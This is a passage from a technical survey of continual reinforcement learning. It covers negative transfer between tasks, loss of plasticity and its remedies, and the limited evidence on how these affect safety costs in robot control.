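None of these changes adds a safety limit, and the experiments do not measure safety cost. In the two-task example, LPG-FTW would start the second task by searching along $(1, 0)$ and settle on $(0.8, 0)$. Because the slope term indicates a better policy in the direction of $(0.8, 0.6)$, the update then moves $L$ to $(1, 0.29)$, the same basis that PG-ELLA reaches. The first task's policy again exceeds its limit of 0.2.

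## Negative transfer from earlier tasks

In the two-task example, learning the second task damaged the policy for the first. Learning earlier tasks can also harm performance on a new one, which is called negative transfer. Lifelong learning is supposed to give the agent a head start on new tasks, so negative transfer removes much of the reason for using it.

### Measuring transfer

Let $R_{\tau,\tau}$ be the agent's success rate on task $\tau$ just after training on it, with all the earlier tasks behind it. Let $R_\tau^{\text{single}}$ be the success rate of a fresh agent that trained on $\tau$ alone. Transfer is the difference:

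$$T_\tau = R_{\tau,\tau} - R_\tau^{\text{single}}.$$

If a fresh agent closes the drawer in 90% of attempts and the experienced one in 30%, transfer on that task is −0.6.

Negative transfer was known before deep reinforcement learning. In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) predicted whether people would accept meeting invitations, using 3,966 examples from 21 people. Their classifier used one person's data to help predict another's decisions. Data from a similar person improved the predictions, but data from a dissimilar person made them worse than using the target person's few examples alone. Both effects faded as the number of target examples rose from 2 to 32. A classifier can thus recover from negative transfer once it has enough new data. A reinforcement learning agent may not, because its policy determines which data it collects, and the failures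 described below last through millions of steps on the new task.

Many studies use a different measure, which they call forward transfer:

$$\mathrm{FT}_\tau = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}_\tau - \mathrm{AUC}_\tau^{b}}{1 - \mathrm{AUC}_\tau^{b}}.$$

Here $\mathrm{AUC}_\tau$ is the agent's success rate averaged over training on the task, and $\mathrm{AUC}_\tau^{b}$ is the same average for a fresh agent. Forward transfer is higher when the agent learns faster, and it can have the opposite sign from $T_\tau$. Suppose a fresh agent always fails in the first half of training and always succeeds in the second half, while the experienced agent succeeds 80% of the time throughout. Forward transfer is $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$ because the experienced agent learned faster, but $T_\tau$ is −0.2 because it performed worse at the end of training.

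Forward transfer exaggerates failures on easy tasks. If a fresh agent's success rate averages 0.9, an agent that never succeeds scores −9, and one such task can dominate an average across tasks. $T_\tau$ can't show any benefit on a task that fresh agents already master, because success rates can't exceed 100%.

### Push-wall after sweep-into

The clearest demonstration is in *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024), revised and retitled *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It uses three Meta-World tasks for a simulated robot arm: sweep-into, push-wall and window-close. Fresh agents learn both push-wall and window-close well within three million steps, with either SAC or PPO.

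Ahn and colleagues then trained one agent per algorithm on all three tasks in order, using plain fine-tuning for three million steps per task. After sweep-into, both agents failed completely at push-wall, but they did much better at window-close, the next task.

Fine-tuning does nothing to protect old tasks, so the trade-off between stability and plasticity can't explain why it fails. This trade-off is the usual explanation for poor learning in a lifelong agent. A method that protects old tasks has to resist changes to the network, which slows learning on new ones.

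A general loss of plasticity doesn't explain the results well either. If the network were losing its ability to learn anything, it should have performed worse on window-close than on push-wall, because it had trained for twice as long by the time it reached window-close. The researchers also tried four methods designed to preserve plasticity, but with all of them, performance on push-wall stayed far below that of a network trained from scratch. Standard indicators of plasticity, such as the number of dormant neurons, gave conflicting readings.

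The window-close result is weaker evidence than it looks, since window-close may be an easy task that even a damaged network can learn. Ahn and colleagues also ran a more convincing test using Progress and Compress, an older method with two networks. An "active column" learns the new task, a "knowledge base" stores what the agent learned before, and an adaptor feeds the knowledge base's features into the active column to help it learn. They ran SAC on the three tasks with and without the adaptor, and with and without resetting the active column to random weights before each task.

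The agent learned push-wall only with a reset and no adaptor. With a reset and the adaptor, it still struggled. A newly initialised network can't have lost its plasticity through long training, so the adaptor must have caused the harm in that case. The experiment lacks a control in which the adaptor is connected to a random knowledge base, which would show whether the old features specifically are harmful or any extra inputs would be.

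### How the harm depends on the pair

To see how common the problem is, Ahn and colleagues picked 24 Meta-World tasks that fresh agents can master in three million steps. They sorted the tasks into eight groups by the first word of their names. They then paired three of the groups, Push, Plate and Sweep, with all eight, once as the earlier task and once as the later one, which gives 39 distinct ordered pairs. For each pair, they drew a task at random from each group and fine-tuned an agent on one and then the other. They did this with ten random seeds and both algorithms, for 780 runs in total.

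PPO generally suffered more than SAC. With SAC, the pattern depended on which task came first:

- Plate tasks rarely caused harm and rarely suffered it.
- Push tasks did little harm to whatever followed them, but agents often failed to learn them after something else.
- Sweep tasks both caused harm and suffered it.

Results were similar on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of simulated control problems. Training first on one of them, keeping a fish upright, rarely harmed performance on the next task, but performance on the fish task often suffered when it came second.

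The researchers chose only tasks that fresh agents master, which left little room for $T_\tau$ to be positive. The runs can therefore show how often earlier learning hurts, but not how often it helps. The comparison of algorithms is also partly confounded by network size, because the PPO networks had half as many units per layer.

Ahn and colleagues conclude that dissimilarity between tasks is a critical factor, as Rosenstein and colleagues had found for meetings. But Ahn and colleagues grouped tasks by name and did not measure similarity, so their experiments don't establish this. They also note that tasks within a group can be quite different. Dissimilarity alone can't explain the Push results either, because the harm depends on whether Push or Sweep comes first, and the two tasks are equally dissimilar in either order. Some tasks seem to need a good starting point more than others do.

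Closely related tasks can interfere too. *Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (2025) includes a baseline that trains one policy on 50 tasks in a row with no special measures. When the tasks differed only in where a point had to navigate, forward transfer was 0.43. When they differed only in the target speed of a simulated running robot called Half Cheetah, it was −4.13. The paper's formula divides by the best improvement any run achieved over the reference, so the size of that number isn't comparable with others in this section, but the negative sign clearly indicates harm.

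### Long sequences

Ahn and colleagues also trained agents on sequences of eight tasks. They built the "Hard" sequence so that six of its seven transitions were between pairs of tasks that had transferred badly in the two-task runs. The "Easy" sequence contains only pairs that had transferred well. The "Random" sequence has eight tasks in a different random order for each seed. The table gives average transfer on each sequence, and forgetting on the Hard one, with SAC before the slash and PPO after it.

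| Method | Transfer, Hard | Forgetting, Hard | Transfer, Random | Transfer, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.500 / −0.624 | 0.504 / 0.331 | −0.193 / −0.425 | −0.096 / −0.379 |
| EWC | −0.457 / −0.676 | 0.512 / 0.281 | −0.260 / −0.375 | −0.071 / −0.536 |
| Progress and Compress | −0.507 / – | 0.472 / – | −0.207 / – | −0.071 / – |
| ClonEx | −0.513 / −0.608 | 0.005 / 0.043 | −0.276 / −0.438 | −0.057 / −0.425 |
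| Reset and Distill | −0.041 / 0.025 | 0.008 / 0.029 | −0.014 / 0.013 | −0.002 / 0.025 |

(Progress and Compress has no PPO figures because its training diverged.)

The average includes the first task, which no earlier task can affect. A figure of −0.500 over eight tasks therefore means that the loss on the other seven averages about 0.57. This is a bad case by design, and the Random column gives a better estimate of the transfer to expect from an arbitrary sequence.

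The most instructive row is ClonEx, which Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*. After each task, ClonEx stores some states and the policy's action probabilities in them, then penalises later policies for departing from those probabilities (behavioural cloning). At the start of a new task, it also tries all the old policies and lets the best one collect the first data. The PPO version in the table has only the cloning. On the researchers' own benchmark, ClonEx reached a final success rate of 87%, against 80% for the previous best method.

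On the Hard sequence, the cloning agent hardly forgot anything, but its transfer was as bad as that of fine-tuning. Cloning preserves whatever policy the agent ended up with, even if the agent never learned the task. A benchmark that reported only forgetting would rate this agent as nearly perfect. Similarly, PPO's lower forgetting with fine-tuning (0.331, versus 0.504 for SAC) is not an advantage, because PPO had learned less in the first place.

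With PPO, fine-tuning lost 0.379 on the Easy sequence, even though every pair of tasks in it had passed the two-task test. Either the test missed some harmful pairs or the harm builds up over a sequence. Loss of plasticity would also cause harm that builds up with training, so the PPO figures may well include both negative transfer and loss of plasticity.

### What carries the harm

Resetting the actor (the policy network) and the critic (the network that estimates future reward) fixes the failure on push-wall, but it doesn't show which part of the old knowledge caused the failure. The main possible causes are the old policy's actions, the old critic's value estimates, and the features inside both networks.

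**Misleading actions.** A robot arm that has learned to sweep keeps sweeping when given a new task, and may never try the movement that task needs. A PPO policy usually chooses actions by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a mean action. Suppose the new task needs an action at least 1 unit above the old mean. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the arm tries such an action in about 2.3% of steps. With $\sigma = 0.2$, it tries one about three times in ten million steps, so an agent trained for three million steps would try one about once on average, which is far too rarely to learn from.

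Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found a second problem with low noise. They proved that, under mild assumptions, PPO's gradients grow at least as fast as $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of its objective at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$. The largest learning rate that keeps training stable shrinks as curvature grows, so lowering $\sigma$ from 0.5 to 0.2 cuts that rate to about a sixth. Their experiments, which included a real robot arm with seven degrees of freedom, support the link between low noise and poor learning on changed tasks.

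*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar evidence from a language model trained on competition mathematics and then on tasks in simulated apps, or in the reverse order. The model did poorly in the second stage when the first had left its outputs with too little randomness. Algorithms that preserved the randomness avoided this problem.

However, collapsed noise can't explain push-wall, at least with PPO, because the settings that Ahn and colleagues list keep $\sigma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Old actions also help more often than they hurt. Wołczyk and colleagues tested 100 ordered pairs of robot tasks and found that letting the old policy collect the first 10,000 steps of data on the new task, instead of using random actions, improved learning on 28 pairs and worsened it on 9.

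Value estimates from an old task can persist in a new one because the critic learns by bootstrapping, adjusting its estimate for one state towards the reward plus its own discounted estimate for the next state. If the critic values a state at 100 because of the old task, and the new task gives no reward there, the next target is still $0.99 \times 100 = 99$. Meanwhile, the actor learns to choose actions that the critic overrates.

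Stale values alone shouldn't last, though. SAC computes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic, which in the experiments of Ahn and colleagues moved 0.5% of the way towards the current critic at each update. If the critic fitted its targets exactly, the stale part would decay at a rate of $0.005 \times 0.01$ per update and halve about every 14,000 updates. The agent makes one update per step, so nothing would remain after three million steps. For the failure to persist, the stale values would have to do lasting damage early on. They might, for example, drive the actor into a region where it collects no useful data, but this is conjecture.

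Wołczyk and colleagues transferred one component at a time and reinitialized everything else. Keeping the critic's hidden layers but giving it a new output layer improved learning on 54 of the 100 pairs and harmed it on 5. When they kept the old output layer as well, the number of harmed pairs rose to 19. The output layer turns features into value estimates, so this is what one would expect if stale values do harm. For the actor, keeping the output layer was better than replacing it.

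Recent results on robots with large pretrained models are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) compared a critic pretrained on 64 tasks with a randomly initialised one. On new scenes and new objects, the pretrained critic started well ahead, but it lost its lead after one round of further training and then fell behind. In *ACCRUE* (2026), however, resetting the critic at each stage made learning less efficient and slightly increased forgetting.

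A network's hidden layers compute features of the input, and features that suit sweeping may obscure information needed for pushing. The adaptor experiment with Progress and Compress is the best evidence for this, though it lacks the control mentioned earlier.

Another result is weaker support than it appears. Wołczyk and colleagues froze the critic's old hidden layers and trained only its output layer. Learning got worse on all 100 task pairs, with an average forward transfer of −1.29. But in ten of those pairs both tasks were the same, so the old features should have been ideal. The freezing itself must therefore have done harm, perhaps because the critic could no longer adapt to the changing policy.

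Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, suggest that features learned early may limit what an agent learns later. They trained agents on ten successive sets of tasks, which involved exploring a grid world and combining objects to make a target object. With moderately varied tasks, success rose from about 0.69 on the first set to 0.94 on the last. With extremely varied tasks, it stalled at around 0.8, while performance on the first set kept improving without further practice. The researchers leave their hypothesis about early features for future work. They also didn't compare their agents with agents trained from scratch on each set, so the plateau may not be negative transfer in the sense defined above.

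The component swaps by Wołczyk and colleagues are the most systematic test of the three suspected causes, but most of their task pairs transferred well. The swaps are therefore better evidence of which components help transfer than of which one hurts performance on push-wall after training on sweep-into.

Stored knowledge can cause the same failure without any change to a network's weights. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) studied AI agents that write programs and notes to help them play a series of game levels. In one game, the action that brought two markers together on level 4 had the opposite effect on level 5, and the original effect returned on level 6. All three runs of the model Opus 5 carried the level 4 rule into level 5. Two of them then rewrote their programs to take the direction as an input, and they found the right direction on level 6 within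 a few actions. The third had only corrected the direction's value, so it repeated the mistake on level 6.

### Reset and Distill, step by step

Ahn and colleagues propose to remedy negative transfer by keeping old knowledge out of the network that is learning. Their method uses a temporary "online" actor and critic for learning and a permanent "offline" actor for retaining old knowledge.

1. Give the online actor and critic random weights, and train them on the new task with ordinary SAC or PPO.
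2. Run the trained online actor on the task and record a large number of states (a million in the main experiments), with the action probabilities it gives in each.
3. Train the offline actor to reproduce those probabilities, together with stored examples from all earlier tasks.
4. Add 10,000 of the new examples to the store, and go back to step 1 for the next task.

With $\theta_\tau^*$ for the weights of the online actor after it has learned task $\tau$, and $\theta$ for those of the offline actor, the loss in step 3 is

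$$\sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}_\tau} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta_\tau^*) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta)\big) + \sum_{(s,k) \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta_k^*)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. $\mathcal{D}_\tau$ contains the new recordings, and $\mathcal{M}$ contains the stored examples from each earlier task $k$. The old networks can be deleted because $\mathcal{M}$ includes their action probabilities.

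The recording in step 2 is useful even with SAC, which already has a buffer full of experience, because much of that buffer comes from earlier and worse versions of the actor. The researchers found that reusing it could make the offline actor worse. Success also fell when they made fewer recordings, but shrinking the store of old examples from 10,000 to 1,000 had no noticeable effect.

On the Hard sequence, this method's transfer was −0.041 with SAC and 0.025 with PPO. This is a large improvement over −0.5 and −0.6, but it follows almost directly from the design, because the online learner is a fresh agent on every task and so has zero transfer apart from chance. The figures mainly show that the offline actor can copy the online learner accurately.

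### What a reset throws away

A reset discards helpful knowledge along with harmful knowledge. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot benefit from earlier tasks. It needs the full training time for every task, even one the agent has already mastered, unless something detects that the task has returned.

Resetting the online actor to random weights may also make exploration less safe, though these experiments measured only success, not safety violations. A robot arm that has learned to avoid a coffee mug loses that behavior at the reset and has to relearn it by knocking the mug over. The offline actor retains the behavior but takes no part in exploring the new task.

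A reset wastes more when earlier learning helps more often, but the evidence conflicts on how often it helps. When Wołczyk and colleagues carried over the actor, the critic and the exploration policy together, learning improved on 70 of their 100 pairs and got worse on only one. They measured forward transfer, which is higher when an agent learns faster, so some of those agents could still have ended with a lower success rate than an agent trained from scratch.

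The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole disagreement. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same formula, algorithm (SAC) and number of steps per task (one million) as Wołczyk and colleagues, also on sequences of ten Meta-World tasks. It reported a forward transfer of −0.265 for fine-tuning, whereas Wołczyk and colleagues reported 0.31. For PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task, the figures were −0.194 and 0.26. The gap could be due to the different task sequences, or to Wołczyk and colleagues giving each task its own output layer, which they had found to matter for the critic.

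Sun and colleagues also found cases where a reset would be a clear mistake. They trained agents with PPO on different modes of the same Atari game, using three seeds for each result. Compared with an agent that resets for every mode, fine-tuning had a forward transfer of 0.53 on Freeway and 0.65 on Space Invaders.

The paper's own method, FAME, briefly tries three policies on each new task: the most recent one, one distilled from all earlier tasks, and a random one. It then starts from whichever does best. It kept the benefits of fine-tuning on the Atari games, where its forward transfer was 0.68 and 0.63. On Meta-World, its two versions scored 0.022 and −0.003, so it avoided the harm but gained almost nothing over a reset.

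Such a trial measures how well a policy performs at the start, which doesn't always predict how well it will learn. The critic pretrained on 64 tasks had a large early lead but then fell behind a randomly initialized one, so anyone relying on a short trial would have chosen the pretrained critic. Sun and colleagues recommend a rigorous statistical test for safety-critical uses such as driving, but measuring early performance more precisely wouldn't solve this problem.

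Large pretrained models may need resets less. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements, on one task after another. With plain sequential fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, the models learned new tasks well and forgot little. The low forgetting depended on combining a large pretrained model, learning from fresh experience, and restricting updates to a small set of added weights. Resetting such a model to random weights would also discard its pretraining, so a fresh copy of the pretrained model is the sensible baseline for measuring transfer.

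## Loss of the ability to learn new tasks

The failure on push-wall depended on which task came before it. Loss of plasticity is a more general failure in which a network, after long training, learns any new task poorly.

Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by comparison with a fresh network. Take the network's present weights, $\theta_{\text{old}}$, and a set of random initial weights, $\theta_{\text{fresh}}$, and train both on the present task with the same optimiser and the same budget. If $c(\theta)$ is the loss on that task, the loss of plasticity is

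$$C = c\big(\mathrm{train}(\theta_{\text{old}})\big) - c\big(\mathrm{train}(\theta_{\text{fresh}})\big).$$

This is the same comparison as $T_\tau$, but it uses loss instead of success, so a single measurement can't distinguish loss of plasticity from negative transfer. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary the next task or remove the earlier ones.

Plasticity can also be measured with a probe unrelated to any real task. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) shift each of the network's outputs by $\sin \epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ drawn uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. They then train the network towards the shifted outputs for a fixed number of steps and measure plasticity as the fraction of the initial mean squared error that this removes. The error always starts at about 0.5, so reducing it to 0.1 gives a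 plasticity of 0.8.

Forgetting differs from losing plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks, because it affects tasks the agent has stopped practising. An agent that keeps its plasticity can relearn an old task as well as it did the first time, even if it has forgotten everything.

### The ant and the Atari games

The best-known demonstration is by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints to move forwards quickly and efficiently, and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. Over 100 runs, PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

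In another experiment, the friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. Average performance over 30 runs rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant was failing in every episode. Negative transfer can't explain this, because there was no earlier task. The training data still changed, because the ant's experiences changed as it learned to move differently. Saving a copy of the policy at three million steps would have preserved a gait that worked at this friction, but a saved gait is little help when the friction keeps changing.

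The effect also occurs without reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each of which was to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model, or worse.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar decline in Rainbow, an agent that estimates the value of each available action and usually picks the best. Rainbow played a cycle of five or ten Atari games, with 20 million frames on each before moving to the next. Each time it returned to a game, it learned more slowly and usually ended with a worse policy, until in some games it stopped improving at all. The researchers compared it with an idealised agent that restarts from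 scratch at every switch. They represented this agent by repeating Rainbow's learning curve from its first visit to each game, rather than training it separately.

By the tenth visit to the game Alien, Rainbow's weights were changing only 20% as much as on the first visit, compared with 75% for an agent that played only Alien for the same total time. Rainbow's training loss was still large, so it still had plenty to learn.

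When Rainbow cycled through different modes of one game, it got worse on Breakout, but it improved with each visit on Freeway and held steady in all but one mode of Space Invaders. Each curve averages only five runs, because some experiments took 50 days. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that abrupt task switches are an artificial test, and finds that networks can keep their plasticity when the world changes gradually. This is encouraging for robots whose joints wear slowly, but less so for robots that are suddenly given a new task. The ant on the constant floor also shows that a steady environment doesn't always prevent the decline.

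### What changes inside the network

Units can stop responding. A ReLU unit, the most common kind, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. While the output is zero, no gradient reaches the unit's incoming weights, so a unit that outputs zero on all the data stops learning. The usual indicator is the dormancy score, which divides a unit's average activity by the average for its layer:

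$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x |h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} \mathbb{E}_x |h_k(x)|}.$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the output of unit $i$ on input $x$, and $H$ is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold. Suppose four units have average activities of 2, 1.9, 0.1 and 0. The layer average is 1, so two units are dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but only one at 0.05.

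In Rainbow, fewer than 1% of the units in the later layers were still active. Abbas and colleagues tested whether this inactivity caused the loss of plasticity by replacing each ReLU with a pair, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so that one of the two is active unless $x$ is exactly zero. The modified agent matched or beat the idealised restarting agent in all five games, although it still forgot each game between visits. It was no better than ordinary Rainbow when each trained from scratch on a single game, so the change seems to help plasticity specifically.

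The features can also lose variety. Record the outputs of the last hidden layer on $n$ states, put them in a matrix with one row per state, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The effective rank is

$$\min\Big\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i} \ge 1-\delta\Big\},$$

with $\delta$ often set to 0.01. For singular values of 60, 39.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the effective rank is 2. When the rank is low, different states get similar features, and the output layer can't easily give them different values. A robot arm might then fail to distinguish an upright mug from a tipped one.

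Weights tend to grow during training, which is easy to track by measuring their average absolute size. According to Klein and colleagues, large weights can saturate units, destabilise gradients and sharpen the loss surface.

Sharpness is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If it is 100, plain gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above $2/100 = 0.02$. *SingularClip* (2026) summarises another account, in which the network runs out of usable directions of curvature. The effective rank of the Hessian, computed with the formula above, measures this. Grieco and colleagues proved that as PPO's action noise shrinks to zero, this rank falls to at most the number of action dimensions times the batch size. For the ant's eight joints and a batch of 64, that is at most 512 directions, however many weights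 the network has.

Agents that store experience can also overfit to early data, which is called primacy bias. If SAC draws 256 stored transitions for each update, makes one update per step and discards nothing, it will have replayed a transition from step $i$ about $256 \ln(N/i)$ times by step $N$. After a million steps, that is about 1,770 times for a transition from step 1,000 but only 27 times for one from step 900,000. Experimenters can test for primacy bias by increasing the number of updates per step and checking whether performance falls. PPO has no such store, so replaying early data can't be why the ant collapsed.

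Finally, in value learning, the critic's targets shift as it learns because it bootstraps, and they grow as the policy improves. If typical values rise from 10 to 100, a 10% error rises from 1 to 10, and the gradient of the squared error becomes ten times larger. Klein and colleagues report that studies disagree about how much these changing targets matter. One study found dormant units even when agents learned from a fixed data set, which suggests that the shifting targets contribute. Another argued that new targets should require changes only to the output layer.

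Runaway value estimates are easy to detect. If rewards never exceed 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, no true value can exceed 100, not counting SAC's bonus for random actions. Bordne and Biedenkapp tracked the largest estimates while training SAC on three simulated walking robots with noisy sensors or motors. Plasticity fell most early in training, but in the hardest settings the main failure was runaway estimates rather than gradual loss of plasticity.

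### The ant again, with its noise recorded

In 2026 Grieco and colleagues repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 seeds and recorded $\sigma$, the size of PPO's action noise, which PPO learns during training. They found that $\sigma$ collapsed along with the reward. The remedies that worked, L2 regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and continual backpropagation (which resets little-used units), both kept $\sigma$ higher.

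To test whether $\sigma$ was a cause, they trained standard PPO with $\sigma$ forced to follow its course in the L2 runs, and it did about as well as L2. They also let $\sigma$ shrink as usual but reduced the learning rate in proportion to $\sigma^2$. This prevented the collapse, but the ant still couldn't adapt to new floors, and the reward stalled slightly above 2,000, about half of what the successful methods reached.

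Turning off the policies' noise also changed the ranking of the remedies. Dohare and colleagues had scored policies with the noise on, and continual backpropagation had done best overall. With the noise off, as engineers often deploy them, policies trained with continual backpropagation earned 20% less reward than those trained with L2.

Grieco and colleagues conclude that $\sigma$ alone can fully explain why these remedies work. This goes too far, since they copied the noise schedule of only one remedy, on one benchmark. Their explanation also can't account for what happened to the image classifiers or to Rainbow, which chooses from a fixed list of actions and has no $\sigma$ of this kind. But their work seriously revises the 2024 result, because it suggests that the ant's collapse may have had more to do with exploration than with worn-out units.

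### Why no single indicator is enough

In Rainbow, gradients shrank almost to zero, whereas in PPO they grow as $\sigma$ shrinks. An engineer who watched for vanishing gradients would therefore miss PPO's collapse.

Whether a unit counts as dormant depends on the inputs and threshold chosen, as *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Dormancy also means different things for different units. A tanh unit stuck near an output of 1 has a high score even though it can hardly learn, and a tanh unit can learn well with outputs near zero, which give it a low score. *Stagnant Neuron* (2026) improved two existing reset methods for multi-agent learning by replacing dormancy with a different criterion.

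The other indicators also have exceptions. Klein and colleagues report that the link between effective rank and performance depends on the learning rate and the type of unit, although a collapse to a very small rank is a reliable bad sign. Weights can also be too small. On the constant floor, L2 kept the ant's weights so small that, according to Dohare and colleagues, it couldn't commit to good behaviour.

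Experiments that change one suspected cause, like the paired ReLUs and the copied noise schedule, are better evidence than any of these correlations. For a particular robot, the most direct check is to train a copy of its network and a newly initialized one on the same new task. This requires extra training and has to be repeated, because a network can pass early on and fail later, as the ant's would have.

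### Remedies and what they restore

Continual backpropagation restores inactive units a few at a time. It keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $w_{ik}$ are the unit's outgoing weights. At intervals, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest $u_i$, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the network's output barely changes. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a set number of updates. With 512 units and a replacement rate of $10^{-5}$, it replaces about one unit every 200 updates.

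In the ant experiments, continual backpropagation kept units active and the effective rank high, but only when combined with slight L2 regularisation. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reported that PPO with continual backpropagation did not fully maintain its plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes two related methods that choose which units to reset by different criteria. ReDo recycles dormant units, and ReGraMa picks units by the size of their gradients.

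L2 regularisation adds $\lambda \lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss to limit weight growth. A variant instead penalises the distance from the initial weights, $\lambda \lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$. This pulls the network towards small, varied weights from which it could learn, rather than towards zero, where it could not. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that "regenerative" methods, which include this variant, helped consistently. They also found that several remedies from other settings failed, and some did worse than no remedy.

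Layer normalisation rescales the inputs to a layer's units so that they average zero, which makes the units less likely to get stuck on or off. The evidence for it is mixed. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation increased loss of plasticity in their tests. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that periodically resetting the whole agent worked better without layer normalisation when sensors were noisy, but better with it when motors were noisy.

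The choice of optimiser matters because Adam, the usual one, can take steps well above the nominal learning rate when gradients change suddenly. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. The decay rates are typically $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so the numerator reacts faster. If gradients have been near zero and then jump to a constant value, the first step is 3.2 times the nominal rate and the tenth is 6.5 times. If both decay rates are 0.99, no step exceeds the nominal rate. On the ant, this setting delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

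If low noise is the problem, resetting $\sigma$ may be enough. Grieco and colleagues trained a robot arm to reach targets in simulation, locked its base joint, and continued training. With $\sigma$ reset to its initial value of 1, the policy solved the changed task within 100 iterations. On a real arm with 50 targets, the resulting policy averaged a score of 0.045, compared with about −0.01 for policies trained without the reset. They tested only one policy per method on the real arm.

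Changing the architecture can also help preserve plasticity. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large networks with many connections removed stayed plastic without resets, while large dense ones did not. Klein and colleagues reviewed about 50 methods and concluded that general-purpose regularisation often works better than methods designed specifically for plasticity.

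### Worse control, unmeasured safety

More training does not always compensate for loss of plasticity, because the loss can do more than slow learning. The ant had a working gait and lost it while still practising, so more training made the controller worse.

Karasahin, Wu and Kocer (2025), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in a simulated quadrotor trained to hover in wind for 20 million steps, with the wind changing every two million. Plain PPO collapsed after 10 million steps, and its final policy succeeded in 30% of tests, compared with 88% with L2. On the worst axis, its mean squared position error was 1.27, compared with 0.49 with L2, which correspond to typical errors of roughly 1.1 and 0.7 metres. They attribute the collapse to dormant units, but they didn't report $\sigma$, so shrinking noise might also explain it.

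Karasahin and colleagues set no safety limit, although a drone that drifts a metre off its mark may hit something, and the "cost" in their method combines reward and training loss. No published study appears to have measured safety cost as plasticity falls. Coursey and colleagues measure safety in lifelong learning but treat plasticity loss as a separate area of research. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) links slow adaptation to violations in simulated driving, but says the paper's measure of adaptive capacity does not fully capture neural plasticity.

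It isn't clear that losing the ability to learn would raise an agent's safety cost. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) argues that early penalties for violations can leave an agent permanently overcautious, a form of primacy bias. In one experiment, a simulated hand had to manipulate a pen under progressively stricter cost limits. Failures became rarer, but at the strictest limit the hand learned not to move at all. An agent that can't keep learning may be safe but useless if it can't unlearn its early caution, or dangerous if it can't adapt to a slippery floor.

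There is better evidence on the safety of one remedy, resetting the whole agent. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which proposed periodic resets, acknowledged that performance briefly collapses after each one. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) measured how resets affect safety in three simulated navigation tasks with hazards. Resets slightly improved the reward of a safety-constrained version of SAC, but its safety cost during training rose sharply while the agent relearned which states to avoid. *Safety Representations* likewise found, in a different task, that resets significantly increased failures and did not significantly improve performance.

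Kim and colleagues train two agents and reset them alternately, so that one keeps its experience while the other is reset. Each agent proposes an action, and the system favours the one with higher estimated value and lower estimated risk, using the estimates of the agent reset least recently. This earned more reward than ordinary resets, with far fewer safety violations during training. The method can't prevent violations at the start, when both agents are untrained.

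## Forgetting safe behaviour after a change of task

Resetting an agent erases the safe behaviour it has learned at a known time. Ordinary training on a new task can also erase this behaviour, but gradually, and the loss may go unnoticed until the old task returns.

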